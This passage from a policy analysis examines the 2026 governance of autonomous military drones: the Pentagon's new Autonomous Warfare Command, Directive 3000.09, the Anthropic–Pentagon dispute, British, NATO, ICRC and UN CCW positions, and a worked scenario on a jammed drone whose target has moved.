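The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses these systems. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

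A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to have an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

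Directive 3000.09 would bind the new commander, because it requires every combatant commander to use autonomous weapons only as the department has tested and approved them. A single headquarters could also set common default actions for lost links, which now vary a good deal between aircraft. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building uncrewed forces quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, so the command will often have reason to see the senior review as an obstacle.

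The rules also depend on the definition of "autonomous weapon", which is disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead. The present categories are hard to apply because a software update could turn a drone that only follows a marked vehicle into one that searches for its own targets. Under the directive, the updated drone would be an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, even though it would look the same from outside. One useful addition would be to require every approval, whatever the weapon's category, to specify what the weapon does when it loses contact.

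### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier may set its own limits on military use of its products. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, maintaining that military decisions belong to the government, not contractors. It denied wanting AI weapons that operate without human involvement. It later labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

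The two positions are further apart than the Pentagon's denial suggests, because Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that passed the senior review, or received a waiver, could be lawful and still violate Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments should decide how a country fights. But a company that knows its model is unreliable has good reason not to supply it for a weapon that nobody can call back. For a jammed drone, the dispute currently matters mainly for models small enough to run on board.

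### Britain, NATO and the Red Cross

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets out the British Ministry of Defence's rules for AI. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers AI across defence, so it applies to cyber-defence agents as well as weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of AI in their organisations. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. Britain therefore allows a weapon to act out of contact in some circumstances, and relies on its officers to judge when this is acceptable.

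NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The governability principle calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It closely resembles the Pentagon's "governable" principle and has the same weakness when the link is down. An onboard timer or boundary check could meet the requirement without a link, but the principle does not require one.

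The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits on targets that apply whether or not a human can be reached. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

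The second proposal deals with information that goes out of date. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target when the commander chose it but is protected by the time the weapon arrives. A tank seldom changes status in this way, so it matters less if the weapon has been out of contact for an hour. The restriction does not remove every danger, because civilians can be standing next to a tank. It would also rule out autonomous attacks on many ordinary vehicles that armies use for supplies, which is one reason military powers might resist it.

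### The UN weapons convention

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026 without deciding whether it would become a treaty.

The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. It lists five measures that states should take. They should:

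- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" give it a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
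- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The "and/or" in the fourth measure matters most when contact is lost. An operator cannot deactivate a drone through a jammed link, but a drone disarmed by a timer would still comply. A drone with only a remote off switch would also comply, even though the switch would fail under jamming. Requiring both the timer and the switch would be safer. Under the third measure, an isolated agent that learns or replans could choose another route but could not expand its own list of targets.

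The draft changed several times afterwards. The ICRC reported that the list had four measures by July, and objected that states had removed the restriction to objects that are military by nature. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch had already asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a revised draft from 3 September, and the experts adopted their final report by consensus the next day.

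Delegates disagreed about how much the final version had lost. In a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair called the agreed elements a "monumental result" and listed human judgment and control among them, but did not mention deactivation. Austria's delegate complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. That would let a state count any limits it set before launch, however wide, as sufficient control.

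The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). ThePrint reported that the United States and Russia had argued earlier in the year that existing law is enough. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The talks ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

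The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The decision keeps a treaty possible but creates no new duty in the meantime for anyone who deploys a weapon.

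### An armed drone whose target has moved

Suppose an operator orders an armed drone to attack a pickup truck that enemy soldiers are using to carry ammunition. The pickup drives off before the drone can fire, and jamming then cuts the drone's link to the operator. The table shows how the US directive and the ICRC's proposals would apply to four things the drone might do next.

| What the drone does | US directive, 2012 | US directive, 2023 | ICRC's proposals |
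|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pickup without losing sight of it and attacks | Allowed | Allowed | No special limit, because an operator chose the target |
| Follows it out of the area the commander set and attacks | No explicit limit on area | Not allowed: the drone must break off, since it cannot ask | No special limit, because an operator chose the target |
| Loses it, finds another pickup of the same model and attacks | Only if senior officials approved such a weapon | Only if senior officials approved such a weapon | Prohibited, because a pickup is not military by nature |
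| Attacks soldiers nearby instead | Only if senior officials approved such a weapon | Only if senior officials approved such a weapon | Prohibited, because the targets are people |

In the last two cases, a waiver for urgent need could replace the senior approval under either version of the directive. The law of war applies in all four. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds many countries, requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the pickup stops outside a school, the danger to civilians may not become apparent to anyone, because the operator cannot see the pickup and the drone may not recognise a school. The experts' draft of December 2025 says the law places obligations on states and people, "not on machines". The commander therefore has to prevent an unlawful attack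 by setting limits before launch that the drone can check for itself.

If the drone loses sight of the pickup, even briefly, it may find a different one instead. Suppose the pickup drives at up to 40 kilometres an hour and disappears under some trees. After 30 seconds it could be anywhere within about 330 metres. If similar pickups are scattered at random, averaging one per 5 square kilometres, and the drone is equally likely to pick any pickup within that distance, it has a 97 per cent chance of picking the right one. After three minutes the pickup could be 2 kilometres away and the chance falls to 37 per cent, so the drone will probably pick a vehicle the operator did not choose.

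A commander could cover this case with a short set of orders. The drone may attack the marked vehicle only inside the stated area, within ten minutes of the operator's last confirmation, and only if it has never lost sight of the vehicle for more than 30 seconds. Otherwise it keeps watching if it can, and returns when its fuel runs low. These orders would comply with both versions of the directive and not need the senior review, because the drone never selects a target. They would sometimes let a real target escape, and they would not protect a school beside the road unless the commander had marked it on the drone's map.

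During the jamming, the drone's cyber-defence agent might detect that something has altered the tracking software. The directive would require the weapon's designers to have guarded against such interference, but no published US rule specifies what the agent should do then. The agent should lock the weapon and leave the flight controls alone, because the enemy may now be choosing the target.
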